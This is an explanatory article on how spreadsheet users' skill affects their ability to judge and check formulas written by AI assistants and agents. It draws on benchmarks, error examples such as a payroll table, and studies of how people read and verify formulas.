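# How User Skill Affects Trust in AI-Assisted Spreadsheet Work

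## Generated formulas and the kinds of user skill

AI-assisted spreadsheet work is the use of an AI system to write formulas, or to build and change whole workbooks, in programs such as Microsoft Excel and Google Sheets. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the system returns a formula or edits the file. Many users are end users, who build or edit spreadsheets as part of another job and not as professional programmers. Their skill with formulas ranges from almost none to professional. This difference matters because an AI system can produce a wrong formula that looks right, and someone has to notice the error.

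### Cells, formulas and ranges

A spreadsheet is a grid. Letters name the columns, numbers name the rows, and each box, or cell, takes its name from both, so that B2 is the cell in column B, row 2. A cell holds either a value that somebody typed or a formula, which begins with an equals sign and computes a value from other cells. A workbook is a file of one or more such grids. Here is a payroll for three people:

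| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name | Hours | Rate | Pay |
| 2 | Ana | 10 | 20 | =B2*C2 |
| 3 | Ben | 12 | 25 | =B3*C3 |
| 4 | Cara | 8 | 20 | =B4*C4 |
| 5 | Total | | | =SUM(D2:D4) |

The formula in D2 multiplies Ana's hours by her rate and shows 200. When the user copies it down to D3 and D4, the program raises the row numbers by one at each step. This is usually what the user wants. But suppose F1 holds a bonus rate that applies to everyone, and E2 holds =D2*F1. When the user copies that formula to E3, it becomes =D3*F2. F2 is empty and the program treats empty cells as zero, so Ben gets no bonus. Dollar signs prevent the shift, so =D2*$F$1 still refers to F1 wherever the user copies it.

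The total uses the range D2:D4, a block of cells that a formula takes together. The correct total is 660. The formula =SUM(D2:D3) would leave out Cara's pay and show 500. This is a silent error, a wrong formula that returns a plausible value and no error message. Excel shows messages for some faults, such as #NAME? for a function it does not recognise, but nothing in the grid shows that the total must include Cara's row.

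A generated formula is one that an AI system has written from a request in ordinary language. Once in a cell, it behaves like any other formula. Its references can shift when it is copied, and it can return a wrong result without showing an error.

### Three forms of AI help

In the simplest arrangement, the user describes the task to a chatbot, gets a formula back as text and pastes it into a cell. The user has at least one chance to read the formula, because they choose the cell and decide how far to copy it down. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, has a similar chat-only mode in Excel. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, this mode can analyse a workbook and answer questions about it without making changes.

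With an AI function, the cell contains the request itself. In Google Sheets, a user can type =AI("Is this comment a complaint?", B2), click a button, and get a word or a sentence back. The answer comes from a language model, and the cell contains no calculation that a reader could trace. Google limits the function to text and gives it access only to the range in the request. In the version history, the new content appears under the name of the user who clicked.

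Excel had a similar function, =COPILOT(), which was still in preview when Microsoft withdrew it on 14 September 2026. According to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, existing cells keep their last result until they recalculate, and then show a #NAME? error. Before withdrawing the function, Microsoft told users to avoid it for numerical calculations and financial reporting, and to use ordinary formulas such as SUM for any task that required accuracy.

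A spreadsheet agent goes furthest. It carries out several steps in a workbook by itself, writing formulas and changing cells as it goes. This is now what an Excel user meets first, since Copilot opens in edit mode by default. In that mode it draws up a step-by-step plan, carries the plan out in the live workbook and reviews the results. A separate plan mode makes it wait until the user has confirmed the approach. Other companies sell or give away agents of the same kind:

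- Claude for Excel, an add-in for Anthropic's paying customers, highlights every cell it updates and attaches a comment, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*. A warning appears before it overwrites existing data.
- ChatGPT runs in a sidebar in both Excel and Google Sheets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* lists it for every plan, including the free one, with limited usage.
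- Gemini, Google's assistant, has been able to build and edit entire spreadsheets in Google Sheets since an update that Google (2026) announced in April. The user answers any clarifying questions and reviews a plan and an outline, as Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets* describes.

When users paste a generated formula into a spreadsheet, they read it in the process. An agent enters formulas itself and may fill several sheets in response to one request, so users who want to know what the sheets contain have to inspect them.

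OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all tell users to check the AI's work. OpenAI asks them to review formulas, calculations and changed cells before they share or rely on the work, and to duplicate an important file first. Anthropic does not recommend its add-in for final client deliverables without human review, or for audit-critical calculations without verification. Google warns that suggestions can be inaccurate. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* cautions that Copilot explains its formulas in fluent language but that the content can still be inaccurate. It also advises against using Copilot for decisions in finance, law or medicine, which is odd because Microsoft lists finance professionals, along with "everyday" spreadsheet users, among the people whom editing with Copilot can help.

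The advice to review generated formulas is sound, but reviewing a formula takes the skill that the assistant is supposed to make unnecessary. Anthropic has described its add-in as a tool for professionals who work extensively with spreadsheets, but a free sidebar also reaches people who use them less.

### Four abilities behind one word

Suppose an assistant wrote the faulty =SUM(D2:D3) in the payroll. A user with spreadsheet skill, the ability to write, read and test formulas, can see that the range stops a row short. A payroll clerk who has never written a formula may catch the mistake through domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject the numbers describe, because she knows that the three employees earn well over 600 between them. Someone practised at instructing an AI might have prevented the error by asking for a total that covers every employee, including any who join later.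 Someone with the habit of testing would have checked the total by adding up the three amounts on a calculator.

That habit depends more on what people do than on what they know. An expert in a hurry can know several ways to test a formula and use none of them. People can also be strong in some of the other three abilities and weak in others. An accountant may have plenty of domain knowledge but write vague requests, and a student may be fluent with chatbots but not know what a normal payroll looks like.

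These kinds of skill depend on one another, though. In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, the spreadsheet researcher Simon Thorne (2024) argues that skill in writing requests depends on knowing the techniques, knowing the domain, planning ahead and being able to verify the output. He suggests that users sketch the flow of information before writing a request, because omissions make the request more ambiguous. He acknowledges that there is little research on whether planning or domain knowledge improves requests.

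Studies that compare skilled with unskilled users often measure skill indirectly. Job title indicates what someone works on, and years of use indicate exposure, but a person can use spreadsheets for twenty years only for simple tasks such as sorting address lists. Tests measure ability most directly, but only for the tasks they include. Writing a formula from scratch is a different task from finding the fault in one written by another person or an AI system.

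Self-rating is the easiest measure of skill to collect, but a weak one. People compare themselves with those around them, and users who have never seen a dollar sign in a cell reference can't take that gap into account. The wording of the scale can also be a problem. *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2008) reported a large survey from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business that offered the choices "extensive experience; some expertise" and "very experienced; high expertise". Each choice combines experience and expertise, and the paper acknowledged that the difference between the two might seem merely subjective. It also cited a 2005 study of 159 end users by McGill and Klobas, who argued for objective measures of spreadsheet knowledge. They found that knowing how to develop a spreadsheet was associated with the perceived quality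 of the result, while knowing how to use one was associated with its effect on decisions. This suggests that spreadsheet skill may itself consist of more than one skill.

### What the most and least experienced users do

The Dartmouth survey is still useful because it shows how much spreadsheet users can differ in what they do. The team put 67 questions to seven populations, including graduates of two business schools, staff of three companies and people on the mailing lists of two software firms, and collected 1,597 responses. They then picked out two groups from opposite ends of the range of experience, each about a tenth of the respondents (165 and 175 people). The more experienced group called spreadsheets critical to their job, rated themselves "very experienced; high expertise" and normally built models of more than 10,000 cells. The less experienced group gave lower answers to all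 three questions.

| Practice | Less experienced group | More experienced group | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always test their models | 8.0% | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Never test their models | 40.6% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| Examine formulas individually | 34.3% | 65.5% | 45.6% |
| Test an extreme case | 23.4% | 67.9% | 45.9% |
| Check selected cells with a calculator | 29.7% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| Use Excel's formula auditing toolbar | 9.7% | 51.5% | 28.0% |
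| Always or usually separate inputs from formulas | 40.5% | 83.6% | 63.7% |

On average, the more experienced users used four methods of checking and the less experienced used two. About 41% of each group had received classroom teaching, so that does not explain the gap. The groups differed much more in their use of books and manuals (73.3% of the more experienced users and 44.6% of the less experienced) and in how many worked on spreadsheets alone (68.3% and 90.3%).

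The differences in the table can't be attributed to skill alone, because the three questions that define the groups mix skill with the stakes and size of the spreadsheets. Anyone has more reason to test a large model that the business depends on than a small list for private use. Baker and colleagues make the same point about their testing figures. The respondents also reported their own habits, and may tick "always" too readily. They were not typical users either. Most came from business, many had advanced degrees, and only about one in nine of the roughly 7,000 Tuck alumni invited replied. The researchers suspected that the gap was even larger in the wider population.

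Even with those caveats, two of the figures bear directly on generated formulas. About four in ten of the less experienced users never tested a model, even though they had mostly built the models themselves and had once understood the logic. About a third of the more experienced users did not examine formulas individually. In 2008, people normally had to learn how to build a very large workbook before they could have one. With an AI agent they no longer need to, so someone with the habits of the less experienced group can now have a workbook as large as those of the more experienced group. A survey from before AI assistants cannot show whether people's habits change when they have larger workbooks.

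### Trust, reliance and Thorne's framework

Trust is the user's attitude that the assistant will produce correct work. Thorne starts from a definition he credits to B. Muir, who studied operators of automatic factory machines. It describes trust as an attitude, held under uncertainty and vulnerability, that an agent will help a person reach a goal. Reliance is whether the user then accepts, checks, changes or rejects the output. Reliance doesn't always match trust. A clerk who doubts a formula but cannot read it may accept it anyway, and an auditor who expects it to be right may check it because her firm requires her to. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong. Dependability is how far people can rely on the finished workbook for correct results.

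Thorne tries to establish what trust in a generated formula should rest on. He gives three reasons not to assume that such a formula is right. Language models hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false. They pick up bias from the human writing in their training data. And users vary in skill, which affects both how they request a formula and how they check it. Bias is unlikely to affect a payroll total, but it could affect a formula that ranks job applicants. Differences in skill matter for every formula, and they would remain a problem even with a much better model than those of 2024, as long as it made any mistakes.

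Thorne's framework has two main dimensions, transparency and dependability. Transparency divides into explainability, which is whether the user gets a clear account of the formula's logic, and visibility, which is whether the user can inspect the underlying model, including its training data and parameters. Dependability, which Thorne applies to the formula rather than the workbook, divides into reliability and ethical considerations. He proposes establishing reliability through regular benchmark tests of known weaknesses, such as requests that contain a negation or require an inference. The ethical considerations cover privacy and fairness. He also adds user feedback, including a confidence figure beside each formula.

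The parts would help an end user to very different degrees. An accurate explanation could help the payroll clerk, but Microsoft itself cautions that a fluent explanation may be inaccurate. Visibility would hardly help her. Thorne concedes that some of the information is unknowable, and even a complete list of parameters would not help her decide whether D4 belongs in the total. A benchmark measures how often a model is right across many tasks, not whether it is right in this cell. On the confidence figure, Thorne notes that language models compute probabilities as they write. He does not address the difficulty that these are probabilities of the next piece of text, and a formula can be a very likely string of characters and still answer the wrong question.

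He is more persuasive about what happens when nobody checks, though his cases predate generative AI and he confusingly uses "mistrust" to mean trust in a system that does not deserve it. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt and growth whose spreadsheet left several rows of data out of a calculation, the same mistake that loses Cara's pay. Governments cited the result, relying on the standing of two Harvard professors and a leading journal when someone should have checked the range. In 2020 the English system for tracing Covid-19 contacts lost about 16,000 positive cases, apparently because an old Excel file format cut off everything beyond about 65,000 rows without an obvious error message.

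These cases show that misplaced trust in a calculation can cause large-scale harm. They are not evidence of how people treat AI-generated formulas, or of whether skilled users are better than unskilled ones at judging what to trust. Thorne ran no experiment and collected no data from users, and he calls the framework a starting point.

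## Errors in generated formulas and the part played by the request

A user checking a generated formula usually sees its result first. A wrong formula may return an error message, an impossible value, or a value that looks right. Whether the user notices the mistake depends on which of these appears and on what they already know.

### Error messages, absurd values and silent errors

Errors that produce an error message are the easiest to notice, but correcting the formula takes more knowledge. O'Beirne (2023), in *ChatGPT and Excel*, tested chatbots on lookup formulas, which find an item in a list and return another entry from the same row. When he asked for one that multiplied each product's price by the quantity sold, ChatGPT mixed up two columns, so the formula tried to multiply by the product's name, which gives #VALUE!. O'Beirne found that telling the chatbot only that an answer was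 wrong was a slow way to get a better one, and that inexperienced users may not be able to explain why it was wrong.

A formula can return an absurd value without an error message, and a user who doesn't know the subject may not notice. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, asked Excel AI, a tool that runs inside ChatGPT, to work out what a man spends on apples in a month. The tool made up 30 days of prices and quantities. The daily costs add up to about $160, but the cell labelled "Total Spending" showed about $1,352. The formula added up a column that multiplied the number of apples by the day's cost, which already included the number of apples. Most people know enough about apples to doubt that total. With an unfamiliar subject, such as insurance reserves, a figure eight times too high might look reasonable.

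Silent errors, which give a wrong result without an error message, are the hardest to notice. The table shows five common kinds, using the payroll for Ana, Ben and Cara from the previous section.

| Kind of error | Wrong formula | Result | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | =AVERAGE(D2:D5) for the average pay | 330, because the range includes the total | =AVERAGE(D2:D4), which gives 220 |
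| Wrong match type | =VLOOKUP("Bob",A2:C4,3) for Bob's rate | 25, which is Ben's rate; Bob is not on the list | =VLOOKUP("Bob",A2:C4,3,FALSE), which gives #N/A |
| Shifting reference | =B2/SUM(B2:B4) for Ana's share of the hours, then copied down | 33% for Ana, which is correct, but 60% for Ben | =B2/SUM(B$2:B$4), which gives Ben 40% |
| Typed-in constant | =B2*20 for Ana's pay | 200, which is correct until her rate changes | =B2*C2 |
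| Misread request | =SUMIF(B2:B4,">=10",D2:D4) for the pay of everyone who worked more than 10 hours | 500, which includes Ana, who worked exactly 10 | =SUMIF(B2:B4,">10",D2:D4), which gives 300 |

VLOOKUP looks for a value in the first column of a range and returns the entry in the same row from a column specified by number. Without FALSE at the end, the formula uses approximate matching, so it can return Ben's entry when Bob isn't in the list.

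A careful reader could notice some of these errors without opening the formula. For example, an average of 330 is higher than anybody's pay. The result doesn't reveal the typed-in 20, because 200 is the right answer today. The shifting reference gives the right result in the first cell, which is the one people are most likely to check.

A model can misread a request in many other ways. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), a paper on training models to write formulas, gives examples of incorrect formulas that ran without an error message. One used SUM where the question called for MAX, and another selected the right rows but returned the wrong column.

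People make the same kinds of mistake in formulas as AI systems do. For *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of AI systems on business workbooks, finance professionals listed ten common errors from real financial models and accounts. The list includes averages over the wrong range, wrong match settings in lookups, wrongly fixed or shifting references, and typed-in constants. These sources do not establish how often each kind occurs in generated formulas, so a checker cannot safely look for just one or two.

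### The tests of 2023

The earliest tests are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones they covered. They are still useful for seeing how a wrong formula arises and what it takes to correct it.

In O'Beirne's most difficult exercise, a list held several prices for each product, with the date each price took effect. He asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot for the price of a given product on a given date. Both returned a formula that found the first price listed for the product, regardless of the date. He had not told them that a product could have more than one price. He added detail three times. After the third addition, ChatGPT returned a longer formula that gave the right price for the first product he tried and a wrong one for the second.

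The cause was a missing match type. Without one, Excel's MATCH function assumes that the list is sorted and searches by repeatedly halving it. In an unsorted list, it lands more or less at random. A user who ran a single test would have accepted the formula. O'Beirne already suspected the formula and knew how to work through the calculation, but still needed several more attempts to get a correct version.

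Thorne (2023), in *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation*, used the Wall task, a standard exercise in research on spreadsheet errors. The user has to prepare a bid for a garden wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. Two people work three eight-hour days at £5 an hour, plus a 20% bonus. Granite costs £5 per cubic foot, and the bid adds a 30% profit margin. The steps are:

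- Materials: 20 × 6 × 2 × £5 = £1,200
- Wages: 2 × 3 × 8 × £5 × 1.2 = £288
- Bid: (£1,200 + £288) × 1.3 = £1,934.40

ChatGPT 4 wrote a single multiplication that left out the eight hours and the hourly wage, and it multiplied materials by labour instead of adding them. The result came to £11,232. Thorne then asked for separate formulas, but the wages were still wrong. When he explained how to calculate the wages, ChatGPT got them right, but its formula for the final price still multiplied everything together and came to £449,280.

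The extra detail corrected only the part of the calculation it described, and Thorne had to know which part was wrong to supply that detail. He also had the right answer for comparison, which someone preparing a real bid would not have. ChatGPT put the numbers into its formulas as constants, so changing the wall's length would have meant editing each formula that used it. Neither Thorne nor O'Beirne measured how often such errors occurred, since each worked through a few problems.

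### Thorne's benchmark of 2025

Two years later, most models could do the Wall task. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, listed 16 models with correct bids and four with wrong ones. The wrong bids were much closer to the truth than in 2023. Two models bid £2,683.20 for granite, the total if wages are counted three times, and another bid £2,308.80, which fits wages counted twice. The £2,683.20 bid is 39% too high, an error much harder to notice than a bid of £449,280. Four wrong answers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a better model can make less obvious mistakes.

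The FLARE benchmark scored models on six more tasks, with one request per task and no follow-up. Two of the tasks led to very different kinds of failure.

One task was to write a single formula that removed duplicates from two cells of names, put surnames first and sorted the result. Of the 17 models in the results, three succeeded. Eight wrote formulas that Excel rejected or that returned an error message, so their users would at least have known something was wrong. The other six produced text with faults such as names in the wrong format or remaining duplicates.

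In the other task, which asked for monthly interest by the "bank method", most failures were silent. Thorne marked four of the 18 models correct. Most of the others used a real method of calculating interest, such as compound interest or a 365-day year, but not the one he wanted.

However, the paper defines the bank method in two ways, first as 30 days in every month and 360 in the year, and later as the actual days in the month divided by 360. On a loan of 10,000 at 6% a year, the interest for January is 50.00 by the first definition and 51.67 by the second. Thorne accepted both kinds of formula but marked five other models wrong that divided the annual rate by twelve, though this also gives 50.00. Some of the recorded errors therefore come from an unclear request.

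*The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reported that the best models got around two-thirds of the tasks right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest weighted score, 0.667, and Excel's own Copilot came second from bottom with 0.191. The two-thirds figure is slightly generous because the scores include partial credit. Gemini, for instance, gained 0.4 on a logic puzzle that no model solved.

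### Results for the models of 2026

An often-repeated success rate for spreadsheet agents is now out of date. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) wrote in April that agents succeeded on 44 to 70% of realistic tasks. The upper end matches the top score of 70.48% that appeared on the website of the best-known test, *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues. The test has 912 questions from online Excel forums, each with several spreadsheets so that a formula can't pass by fitting only one set of numbers.

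Companies have since reported much higher scores. The software vendor GPT for Work, in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*, ranked itself second to an entry with 94.25%. AnotherWrapper's *Spreadsheetbench V1* (2026), a site that collects published scores, listed 89.3% for the model MiniMax M3 and 87% for Qwen3.7 Max in October. These scores are sellers' claims or were gathered second-hand, and they may not all cover the same questions. A score of 94.25% is exactly 377 questions out of 400, but no whole number of questions out of 912 gives that percentage.

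Two newer tests use longer tasks. The 321 tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* involve, on average, a workbook of almost 12 sheets and changes to almost 600 cells. The *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, uses financial models that would take an expert at least five hours to build. Results for this version end on 20 October 2026, when Vals AI replaced it with one that uses a different AI system to mark the work.

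| Test | System | Score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.89% | Whole tasks correct |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.20% | Cells correct, among those that needed changing |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2*, 30 tasks | Claude for Excel | 15.4% | Best of four spreadsheet products |
| Vals AI | Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.67% | Cell matches and partial credit |
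| Vals AI | GPT-6 Astra | 71.70% | Cell matches and partial credit |

The marking accounts for much of the difference between the two tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.68% on *SpreadsheetBench 2* and 52.62% with Vals AI. But models have also improved, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 75.24% with Vals AI. The *SpreadsheetBench 2* leaderboard lists only results from March, so its 34.89% probably understates what the newest models can do.

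Asking a similar AI system to find and fix these errors is not reliable. *SpreadsheetBench 2* also gave models workbooks in which experts had planted errors, without saying what or where the errors were. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, fully repaired 12% of these workbooks.

### What a task score says about each formula

In the strictest tests, one wrong cell is enough to fail a task. On *SpreadsheetBench 2*, changing a cell that should have stayed the same also fails the task. A score of 34% on whole tasks therefore does not mean that 66% of the formulas are wrong.

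If each of *n* cells has the same probability *p* of being right, and errors in different cells are independent, the probability that the whole task is right is *pⁿ*. The financial modelling tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* required changes to about 1,165 cells on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34% of them correctly. Solving *p*¹¹⁶⁵ = 0.34 gives *p* ≈ 0.9991, or about one wrong cell in 1,100.

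The measured figure was about one in ten. The calculation fails because errors in a workbook occur together. If someone types the wrong hourly rate for Ana, her pay and the total are both wrong, even though both formulas are correct. If an agent writes one wrong formula and copies it down a column of 1,000 rows, all 1,000 cells are wrong. Some workbooks therefore contain hundreds of wrong cells while others contain none.

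The share of wrong cells can differ from the share of wrong formulas, because a formula that refers to the right cells still gives a wrong answer if one of those cells is wrong. When a model builds a workbook from scratch, Vals AI checks formulas and numbers separately, and a formula passes if it refers to the right cells. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. A user who reads every formula and finds no errors would still need to check the inputs.

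The original SpreadsheetBench is more relevant to someone who wants a single formula, but it has the opposite bias. Its questions come from forums, where people go when they are stuck, so they are probably harder than most everyday requests. No published score measures how often an assistant gets a simple formula such as =SUM right, but the rate is likely to be much higher than any of the percentages in the table.

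### What a vague request leaves open

All these tests depend on each task having a right answer. To ensure this, *SpreadsheetBench 2* had each task reviewed by two finance professionals who had not written it, and the team revised or dropped any with ambiguous wording. Its instructions average 429 words, whereas real requests are often a single sentence.

Suppose the owner of the business with the three employees asks an assistant, "What is our average hourly rate?" Two formulas are defensible:

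- =AVERAGE(C2:C4) adds the three rates, 20, 25 and 20, and divides by three. The answer is 21.67, the rate of the average employee.
- =D5/SUM(B2:B4) divides the total pay of 660 by the 30 hours worked. The answer is 22.00, the cost of the average hour.

The second is higher because Ben, who has the highest rate, also worked the most hours. To compare wages with another firm's, the owner probably wants the first. To budget for 10,000 hours of work with the same mix of staff, she needs the second, and using the first would leave her about 3,333 short. Neither formula contains a mistake, so testing the formula alone would not show that she had used the wrong one.

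The owner could have avoided the problem by asking for the average cost per hour worked. But she would have had to know that there are two averages, and she would not learn this from seeing 21.67 in a cell.

A model may well be able to calculate both answers but not mention that there are two. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested this with 120 ambiguous database questions per model. Even when a model could answer every clear version of a question correctly, it gave all the interpretations of the ambiguous version in only 12 to 28% of cases. The rate may differ for spreadsheets. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that models give several answers, each with the interpretation behind it. The owner would then see both 21.67 and 22.00 and could choose between them.

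Users often want gaps in their requests filled. In 2023 Thorne asked ChatGPT for a formula to grade students. He specified a first for averages of 70 or more, an upper second for those from 60 to "less than 69", and a fail for anything that no rule covered. Taken literally, the request would have failed a student with 69. ChatGPT's formula gave that student an upper second, which is surely what Thorne meant, and he called the formula accurate. The same kind of guessing produced the wrong prices in O'Beirne's exercise.

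Small changes in wording can also affect the result. When Grossman and colleagues described the apple purchases as lasting "30 consecutive days", Excel AI built a correct, reusable workbook. When they wrote "a month" instead, it built the workbook with the $1,352 total, in which the daily costs were typed-in numbers. The wording may not have been the only cause, since further runs of the same request returned different workbooks.

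### Do skilled users get better formulas?

There is very little direct evidence that skill improves the request. None of the studies described here gave skilled and unskilled users the same task and compared the formulas they got back, though such a comparison would be fairly easy to run. For now, the claim is based on experts' experience.

That experience does suggest some advantages. O'Beirne knew that VLOOKUP cannot return a value from a column to the left of the one it searches. When he added this to his request, ChatGPT switched to a method that worked. Grossman and colleagues ended each request with instructions to create an Excel model, use cell formulas, and provide a file to download. A user who does not know the difference between a formula and a typed-in number is unlikely to think of asking for formulas. Even with that instruction, their first attempt at the Wall task produced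 correct numbers but no formulas, and they needed a follow-up request to get a proper model. They concluded that such tools were not suitable for novices, but they had used only one tool, based on an older model, and had not tested any novices.

Experience with spreadsheets may not be enough to make a clear request. Sabouri and colleagues interviewed eight participants, most of whom had used spreadsheets for more than five years, and three had trouble stating their goals and constraints.

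Better models should reduce part of the skilled user's advantage. Knowing the limits of VLOOKUP matters less if the model reliably picks a suitable function. But even with a better model, a request for the "average hourly rate" is ambiguous unless the file makes the owner's purpose clear or the system prompts her to specify which average she needs. Specifying the right average depends more on domain knowledge than on skill with formulas. A payroll clerk who has never written a formula might ask for the cost per hour worked because she reports that figure every month, while a spreadsheet expert who is new to the firm might ask for the average and accept the first answer.

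## Understanding a formula written by an AI

A clear request does not guarantee a correct formula, so the user still has to judge what comes back. Suppose a company lists its orders in a sheet, with the region in column A, the quarter in column B and the amount in column C. A sales manager asks an assistant for the average order in the North region in the first quarter, and it writes:

=SUMIFS(C2:C200,A2:A200,"North",B2:B200,"Q1")/COUNTIFS(A2:A200,"North")

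This formula is wrong. It adds up the North's first-quarter orders but divides by the number of North orders in the whole sheet, and the spreadsheet shows no error message.

### Reading the formula step by step

To read the formula, the manager has to know what its functions do. SUMIFS adds up the cells in its first range, but only in rows that meet the conditions that follow. Each condition takes two entries, a range and the value to look for in it. Here the function adds amounts from column C where column A contains "North" and column B contains "Q1". COUNTIFS counts rows instead of adding up cells, so its first entry is the range for its first condition. Someone who knows only the older SUMIF function could misread SUMIFS, because SUMIF takes the range to add up last.

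She then has to check the cells the formula refers to. She needs to know whether column C holds the order amounts or the quantities, whether the orders stop before row 200, and whether everybody who enters them spells the region "North". If column B contains a formula that works out the quarter from a date, she needs to check that formula too, since the company's financial year may not start in January.

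Next she has to work out that the formula divides the total of the North's first-quarter orders by the number of North orders in all quarters. This is difficult because COUNTIFS includes every quarter when it has no condition on the quarter, so she has to notice something that is missing. Someone who skims for familiar words will find "North", "Q1" and a division, which looks like everything the request needs.

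Finally, she has to compare that meaning with the request. An average divides a total by the number of items in that total, so both halves of the formula must cover the same orders. Adding the missing condition, B2:B200,"Q1", to COUNTIFS would correct the formula. A simpler fix is =AVERAGEIFS(C2:C200,A2:A200,"North",B2:B200,"Q1"), which rules out this mistake because it has only one set of conditions.

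### What different users would notice

Suppose the North had ten first-quarter orders worth 5,000 in total. The correct average is 500, but the formula's result depends on how many later orders the sheet contains.

| When the manager looks | North orders in the sheet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 10 | 500 |
| Early April | 12 | 416.67 |
| End of December | 40 | 125 |

In March the formula gives the right answer, because every order in the sheet is from the first quarter. From April on, the result falls with each new order, although the first-quarter average can no longer change.

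A manager who knows the business but can't read formulas may well notice the 125 in December, especially if the North never takes orders below 300. She still wouldn't know where the fault was, and might suspect the order data. In April she would probably accept 417, which is a believable average, unless she remembered the figure from March.

An analyst who is skilled with spreadsheets but new to the company might see nothing odd about 125. But if he reads the formula, he can find the missing condition on any of the three dates, even in March, when the result is correct. A user with both kinds of knowledge has two chances to catch the error and can also fix it, while a user with neither would probably accept all three results.

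These are guesses about an invented case, and they assume that people use the knowledge they have.

### How well professionals read formulas

People who work with spreadsheets every week can explain a formula and still not know where its numbers come from. In *Measuring Spreadsheet Formula Understandability* (2012), Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen tested 40 employees of Robeco, a Dutch asset management company. The employees had used Excel for an average of 9.4 years. Half called themselves basic users and half power users. They were shown 15 formulas from real financial spreadsheets, all of which predated AI assistants.

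The participants did three things with each formula, and each had a score from one to four:

- They rated their own understanding. The top rating meant that they understood the formula well and could change it.
- They explained the formula in words. Full marks required both the operations, such as a sum, and what the result meant in that spreadsheet.
- They listed every cell the formula depended on, including the cells that fed those cells. Listing only the cells that appeared in the formula itself earned two points.

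The self-ratings agreed fairly well with the explanations but not with the lists. For six of the 15 formulas, the median self-rating was four and the median score for the list was two. These were short formulas such as =G11+G15 and =D36/D38. Most participants could see which two cells the formula used but did not trace where the numbers in those cells came from. The longest chain of references behind =D36/D38 ran through six cells.

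Hermans and colleagues concluded that users tend to overestimate their ability to understand and change formulas. The evidence for this is not quite as strong as it sounds. Listing a long chain of cells is tedious, so some participants may have stopped early, and users can explain that =D36/D38 is a division without knowing the whole chain. But they do need the chain to know whether the result is right, or what else a change will affect. In the order sheet, a reader could understand every part of the formula and still not realise that column B labels January to March as the fourth quarter of the financial year.

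The study also compared the scores with features of the formulas. Nesting (putting one calculation inside another) had the strongest link with poor explanations, with a rank correlation of −0.88, where −1 would mean that deeper nesting always went with a lower score. The number of separate ranges also mattered (−0.69), but the total number of cells did not, since a sum over 41 cells in one block is as easy to read as a sum over two cells. Long chains of cells went with worse lists (−0.79) but had no significant effect on how well people thought they understood the formula, so users may not realize that there is more to trace.

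The paper also reports that conditions such as IF make formulas harder, but its data on this point contain mistakes. Two formulas that contain no condition are marked as conditional, and one that begins with IF is not. With only 15 formulas, three wrong entries could change the result. Participants did complain about conditions, however. One said of IF and VLOOKUP, "I still need to look twice when I see one."

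By these measures, the average-order formula is harder than any of the six that participants rated as easy and then failed to trace. It divides the result of one function by the result of another, refers to three columns, and has three conditions. Two of the conditions are in one function and only one is in the other, and this mismatch causes the error.

The published scores are medians across all 40 people. They don't show whether the power users read formulas better than the basic users did, which is the most important comparison for judging the effect of skill.

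### Checking the procedure and checking the data

The manager can check the formula without reading it. She could filter the sheet to the North's first-quarter orders and select their amounts, and Excel would display their average, 500, at the bottom of the window. In April or December this check would reveal the error in less than a minute, but in March the formula would also return 500, and she would conclude that it was right.

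In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) distinguish checking what the AI did (procedure-oriented) from checking whether the data make sense (data-oriented). They studied when people use each approach. Their 22 participants worked at a large software company. Half used mainly spreadsheets for analysis, and 13 had no more than basic programming skills.

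The participants checked answers that OpenAI's Code Interpreter had produced by writing Python code. A prototype showed them the AI's plain-language explanation, its code, and tables of the data before and after each step. Eight of the ten main tasks contained errors. Each person did one to four tasks while thinking aloud, which gave the researchers 52 checks to analyse.

In 41 of the 52 cases, the participant started with the procedure. Participants turned to the data more often once they suspected a problem. On 31 occasions someone noticed a possible problem but had not yet confirmed it, and on 17 of these they went on to examine the data. Someone who can't follow the procedure may therefore never notice the problem that would lead them to examine the data.

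One task involved almost the same kind of mistake as the average-order formula. The question was how many items bought in November had been returned, and the goal was to count different products. The AI selected the right rows but added up the units instead. One participant, a programme manager who worked mainly in spreadsheets, went through the original data by hand, but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect. They accepted the AI's answer because it matched theirs, but both rested on the same misreading.

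In a task about flights, people judged the same wrong answer differently. The AI had applied its filters in the wrong order and counted bookings as if they were flights. A data analyst and a software engineer noticed from the explanation that the steps were in the wrong order. A technology strategist who had never used Python thought that 2,800 flights "felt like a lot" for one day, investigated, and found the error too. Another software engineer, with 15 years' experience, was sceptical at first but, after comparing the explanation and the code with the data, decided that the result looked more or less correct.

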